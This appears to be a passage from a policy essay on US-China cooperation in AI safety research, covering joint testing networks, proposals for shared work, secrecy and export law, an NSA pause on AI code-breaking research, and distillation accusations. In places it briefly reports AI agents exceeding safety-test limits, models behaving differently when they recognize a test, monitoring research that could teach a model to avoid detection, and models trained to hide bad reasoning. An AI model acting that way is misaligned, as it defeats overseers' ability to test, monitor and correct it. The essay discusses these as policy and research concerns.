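The network held its first joint test in November 2024, using Inspect and Project Moonshot. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led that test. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network published the results in July 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing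 exercise* (2025) reports that its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests.

The participants listed for the second and third tests include every current member of the network except the United States, so neither of the two countries with the most advanced AI is listed. The American institute has remained active in other ways. It hosted the network in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated testing. NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to, said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, which suggests that even work on technical standards is partly competitive.

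In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance explains how to choose a test, compare results fairly, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records. It is public, so Chinese testers can follow it without joining the network. But they can't ask its writers questions as easily as members can, and they can't see test data that members share only with one another.

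China's AI safety institute, CnAISDA, could take part in joint research. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says that China founded the institute in June 2025 and that its leaders include Yao, Xue and Yi Zeng. All three already work with foreign scientists in these dialogues or networks. CnAISDA and the network could jointly test the same open-weight model, for example by checking whether it makes false statements in Chinese and English. This would avoid most of the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because neither side would need access to the other's secret models or weapons research.

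### Proposals for American and Chinese research

Several experts have proposed joint work that the two governments could begin without a broad agreement on AI. In a November 2025 article described by ITIF, an American technology think tank, Daniel Castro argued that the two countries could do joint research, report incidents and test each other's models for weaknesses without having the same laws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which the United States, China and other countries would begin research on verification early, invest in shared research infrastructure, and only later turn their cooperation into a formal agreement.

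Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua made one of the most detailed Chinese proposals in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly and could work towards common methods for testing models, classifying risks, reporting incidents and releasing models responsibly. Xiao would start with preventing terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, because both governments share that goal.

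Some of Xiao's proposals fall into areas that Bucknall and colleagues' table lists as lower-risk. Incident reports and risk categories are protocols, and compatible watermarks for AI-generated content are a form of verification. But biological misuse, which Xiao considers a logical place to start, is one of the hardest subjects to test jointly. Under the London scientists' approach, the two countries could still coordinate on defences such as DNA screening while keeping their tests of dangerous biological knowledge separate.

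Two of Xiao's colleagues made narrower suggestions. Sun Chenghao proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts, and Zhou Bo hoped the two countries might develop common rules, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026).

American experts discussed similar ideas at the Brookings Institution in October. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Sheehan suggests technical exchanges on testing for loss of control, testing models that behave differently when they recognize a test, and building sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run risky experiments. These are good candidates for joint work because both countries' developers have had agents go beyond the limits of safety tests, and because the researchers would not need to discuss biological or nuclear weapons. However, they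 might have to discuss how to break out of a computer system, and that knowledge is useful to hackers.

At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings preferred to start with "selective sharing" of limited or already public information about incidents. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic, a view consistent with Bucknall and colleagues' low ratings for protocols.

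*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticizes export controls and "technological blockades", and calls cooperation "the most rational choice" because no country can deal with global problems alone. That reason isn't enough to establish this, since in the racing models two states can both prefer a safer world and still race because each fears falling behind. Supporters of joint research have to show that a particular project would leave each side better off even if the competition continued.

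Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political. New sanctions just before a meeting make technical cooperation harder, and Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet than they used to. Some researchers worry that taking part could make travel harder for them. Xiao recommends meeting online or in other countries, which may be one reason London and Singapore have been useful.

### What these efforts have changed

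The dialogues have produced far more agreement than new research. Scientists from both countries have signed five statements, agreed on two lists of research priorities and helped review the evidence on AI's risks. These documents have given experts a common vocabulary. Xiao, for example, uses the International AI Safety Report's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks to organise a proposed agenda for the official talks.

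The network's joint tests are research, but they have no Chinese participant. American and Chinese scientists don't seem to have jointly produced a new safety method or a set of test results through any of the main dialogues. Individual researchers write safety papers together, but they would probably have written most of them without the dialogues.

It is harder to tell whether developers have changed what they do. The 17 Chinese companies signed their safety commitments in 2024, after the first international dialogues, but Zhipu's record on its Seoul commitments shows that signing them is not evidence of better practice. Zhipu did change its practice when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, four months after the London scientists recommended delaying some releases of powerful open-weight models. But the company had other reasons for caution, and American companies had already delayed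 releases.

The international dialogues could influence Chinese policy through the people who attend them. Yao helped found the dialogues and is now one of the leaders of China's safety institute. He may have brought ideas from the dialogues to the institute, but he might also have held the same views and post if the dialogues had never taken place.

Casper, Mindermann and their colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on research is not enough. They write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse material, they say the science is fairly mature and the main problem is getting developers to adopt common standards. In cases like these, another joint research project would help less than a rule requiring companies in both countries to use existing methods.

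## Secrecy law and proposals to classify alignment research

Governments can make companies use safety methods and can also stop them from sharing those methods. As of December 2026, American law gives the government almost no power to stop a private company from publishing an ordinary alignment paper. The law is stricter about sending unpublished work to a Chinese company.

### What American law can keep secret

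Under a 2009 executive order, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They can't classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. They therefore can't classify an alignment paper that Anthropic wrote with its own money and data. They could classify alignment research that the government paid for, or a company's model test that used secret military data.

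Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about how to design them is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979, the government won a temporary court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech. The rule would cover an alignment paper only if the paper included nuclear secrets, such as the answers to a test of what a model knows about bombs. Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI methods born secret.

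The government can also order inventors to keep an invention secret after they apply for a patent on it, even if they developed it privately. Thousands of these secrecy orders are in force. Each lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. A company can avoid such an order by publishing an alignment method without applying for a patent.

Export controls are more likely to affect sharing with China. They cover some technical information as well as goods, and giving controlled information to a Chinese engineer in California can count as exporting it to China. But the rules exempt published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. A company's research can qualify if the company is free to publish it and intends to do so.

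Google can therefore post an alignment paper online, where Zhipu's engineers can read it. But it would probably need a licence to email Zhipu an unpublished manual on the same method, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. Export law thus makes it easier to give a safety method to everyone, including criminals, than to share it privately with one Chinese company. This is a problem for sensitive work, which Blomquist and colleagues suggested sharing through trusted intermediaries.

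### The export order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department showed how suddenly it can use export controls against an AI company. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a disagreement between officials and the company about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic responded to the order by suspending access for all customers. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

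The order restricted models and did not mention papers. But it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British or Chinese alignment researcher at the company would have needed a licence to study those models.

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Cyber Security News reports that the department relied partly on its power to control "emerging and foundational technologies". An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing controlled technology to them. Officials might try to use the same power to restrict unpublished alignment methods, but the exemption for published work would still apply.

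An earlier rule, from January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It did not treat alignment methods as a separate category. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

### Chinese secrecy and data rules

China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. State institutions must check information for secrets before publishing it. The law also protects "work secrets", which are less sensitive but could still cause harm if leaked. Officials have wide discretion over what counts as secret, so Chinese researchers may be more cautious with foreigners than the law requires. A private company's alignment paper is most at risk of falling under the law if it draws on government work.

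Under China's Data Security Law of 2021 and later rules, a company has to pass a government security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad, meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. A paper on training a model to be honest would rarely include such data, but a record of AI attacks on Chinese power companies might, and that record could be very useful to American safety researchers.

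China also restricts exports of some AI technologies and added new controls in October 2026. Chinese developers still publish papers and model weights, so open publication remains the easiest legal way to share safety research in both directions.

### Proposals for a secret national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, made the best-known proposal for a secret American AGI project in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

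The chapter *Lock Down the Labs* names two things to protect: model weights, which a thief could copy as a single file, and "algorithmic secrets", the technical breakthroughs needed to build more powerful AI. According to the chapter, stealing the secrets would help China as much as a computer cluster ten or more times as large.

Aschenbrenner wants all research staff to have security clearances, work in secure facilities and learn only what their jobs require. He doesn't list alignment methods as a separate secret, but he makes no exception for alignment researchers. Many of their methods would also be hard to separate from algorithmic secrets. For example, he names reinforcement learning as an important field for breakthroughs, and developers also use it for alignment.

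He argues that secrecy would make AI safer. With a lead of one or two years, American developers could take time to control their systems, but with a lead of one or two months they would have to rush. The argument covers the safety of American AI, but not how China would control its own systems when it reached the same level.

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The proposal covered funding and speed and didn't mention alignment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what a national project would need, warns that Chinese spies could steal from or sabotage American laboratories. It has chapters on securing buildings, chips and staff, and one on controlling the AI itself. In a project organised this way, alignment researchers would probably work under the same secrecy as everyone else.

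*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that developers keep their capability research private but publish alignment code, training procedures and tests in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. It argues that if the United States classified a better way to detect deceptive answers, its adversaries would keep using less safe methods. Like OpenAI's 2018 charter, the plan has the weakness of assuming that developers can separate the two kinds of research.

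*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. It argues that describing the world as a dangerous race between states makes such a race more likely. If that is right, a secret American project could increase enmity between rivals, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity leads rivals to take fewer precautions.

### What the government has made secret so far

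Officials do not seem to have classified alignment research as such in 2025 or 2026, but the American government has kept much of its own testing of AI models secret.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies volunteer to show the government their most powerful models before anyone else. According to RUSI, a classified threshold determines which models qualify. The government finished a framework for evaluating them by 1 August, but Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, also examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled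 back several models.

This secrecy could hinder the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects with China, because American officials can't explain their practice in much detail while keeping the framework secret. They could still discuss public tools such as Inspect.

### The cases for and against classifying alignment research

Some alignment papers would help a rival build better AI. A company that explains how it stopped a model from deceiving people may have to describe the model's training data and how the model learned to reason. A paper on monitoring could also show a hostile user, or a future model that reads the paper, how to avoid detection. Methods for controlling AI reliably could make it more useful to the Chinese army.

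Aschenbrenner cites the early atomic bomb project as evidence that secrecy can work. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a worse result and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. Fermi's measurements helped people build a reactor, so the example supports secrecy about capabilities more than secrecy about safety.

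Secrecy also slows the side that keeps the secrets. Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security might slow American laboratories by about 10%, and thinks this is much better than letting China steal everything. At that rate, a laboratory would lose about 1.2 months of progress in a year. Secrecy would preserve more of the American lead only if it delayed China by more than 1.2 months. Such a delay is plausible if the secret is a breakthrough in training, but less so if it is an alignment method that adds little to a model's abilities.

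Slowing alignment research would also set back American developers, who need the methods themselves. Fewer people could find mistakes in classified work. Most foreign researchers couldn't take part, since American security clearances are generally open only to citizens. Researchers would have less published work to learn from, and Anthropic's automated researchers made less progress against sycophancy without such work.

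Finally, China would lack the methods unless it discovered or stole them. Classification is therefore easiest to justify for work that reveals a lot about capabilities and would do little to make a rival's AI safer. Some papers fit this description, but a rule that classified all alignment research would also cover simple, useful findings, such as OpenAI's warning that penalizing a model's bad thoughts can train it to hide them.

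### What happened when the government tried to control cryptography

The history of cryptography, the study of codes, suggests what might happen. The NSA dominated American research in the field until the 1970s, when academics began to publish their own discoveries. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

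The next year, an NSA employee wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that publishing work on cryptography could break the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyers advised two of Hellman's students not to present their papers at a conference, so Hellman presented them himself. In 1978, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one from a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and one from the inventors of a device for scrambling voices. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests. That year, Justice Department lawyers also concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas.

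The NSA then tried persuasion. From 1981, researchers could choose to send it their papers before publication. Some did, but public research continued to grow. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students Hellman had stood in for. Xerox agreed, but an activist obtained a copy and posted it online.

In 1985, President Ronald Reagan made it government policy to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify research where national security requires control. Today's export rules reflect the same idea by exempting fundamental research. The government still restricted exports of encryption software in the 1990s, but it lifted most of the limits in 2000, after lawsuits and pressure from industry.

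Supporters of secrecy can point to one lasting success. In 1974, IBM researchers designing a cipher that became the American standard discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking codes. They strengthened the cipher against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. The secret lasted about 16 years, until two Israeli academics published the method around 1990. Only a few people at one company had to keep it, and the government could not have imposed the same secrecy on a whole field.

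But that secret left other people less safe. Japanese engineers published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, apparently without knowing about the method, which academics soon used to break the cipher. Export limits had also led companies to build deliberately weak encryption into software for foreign customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many web browsers into using it, which put Americans at risk too.

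Alignment research resembles public cryptography in some ways. Universities in many countries work on it, and they can run useful experiments on small open-weight models. But only a few companies can study the most powerful models, so they could keep some results secret for longer, as IBM did.

The government also has less reason to want secrecy for alignment research than it had for cryptography. The NSA benefited when foreign codes were weak, because it could read the messages. The United States would gain much less if Chinese companies couldn't control their AI, and might suffer badly. The case for classifying alignment research therefore depends mostly on how much the research would strengthen Chinese AI.

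### The new dispute over AI and codes

The NSA is again trying to control cryptography research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but not in the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

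According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, all three companies paused their research at the NSA's request. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

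Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that industry and independent experts disagree and think the controls would damage national security. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two American companies found weaknesses independently, so a Chinese company only months behind may soon find them too.

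This research produces findings about dangerous capabilities, not alignment methods. But the pause shows that the government may not need a law to stop a company from publishing. AI companies want its contracts and goodwill, and since June they have known that it can suddenly restrict their products. Officials could make a similar request about an alignment paper, especially one that revealed a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards.

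### Accusations that Chinese companies copied American models

The dispute over distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has made Americans more suspicious of Chinese developers. Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies routinely distil their own models and that academics often use the technique in research. Americans object that Chinese companies did it on a huge scale and without permission.

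In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Defense One (2026). OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek that month. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

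The FBI, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the advisory named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of their distillation. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

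China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's progress came from its own efforts. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry also called the claims groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The two governments therefore disagree about both what happened and whether distillation is wrong. The American companies have a commercial interest in the accusations, and people outside the companies cannot easily tell how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

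### How the dispute affects safety research

The accusations concern the outputs of commercial models, not published safety papers. A Chinese engineer who reads an Anthropic paper and applies its method doesn't break any rule about distillation.

The dispute could still affect safety research. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering certain parts of a conversation's history, to make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. Outside safety researchers sometimes edit a conversation to see how a model reacts, so this restriction may also limit their experiments.

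Distillation may also increase China's need for safety methods. According to Fox News, Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. For example, if a company trains a model only on Claude's answers to programming questions, the model may learn to program well without any examples of Claude refusing to write a virus. Anthropic uses this to argue against distillation, but it is also a reason to help Chinese developers add their own safeguards.

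Sanctions would make it harder for American companies to help Chinese ones with safety. By mid-October, the United States had not added any Chinese company to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. If it added DeepSeek or Moonshot, American companies would probably need a licence to send them unpublished safety methods, as they already would for Zhipu.

So far, the accusations haven't ended contact between the two countries. Chinese scientists took part in the Singapore safety meeting in May, three months after Anthropic's complaint, and the official AI dialogue began 12 days after the September advisory. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the governments could take up distillation at later meetings but would get results only once they trusted each other more. Nobody seems to have measured whether the dispute has led American companies to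 publish less safety research.

American measures against distillation and chip purchases could eventually make sharing less risky. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the American lead grew as a result, a safety method that made Chinese AI slightly more capable would be less likely to put China ahead.
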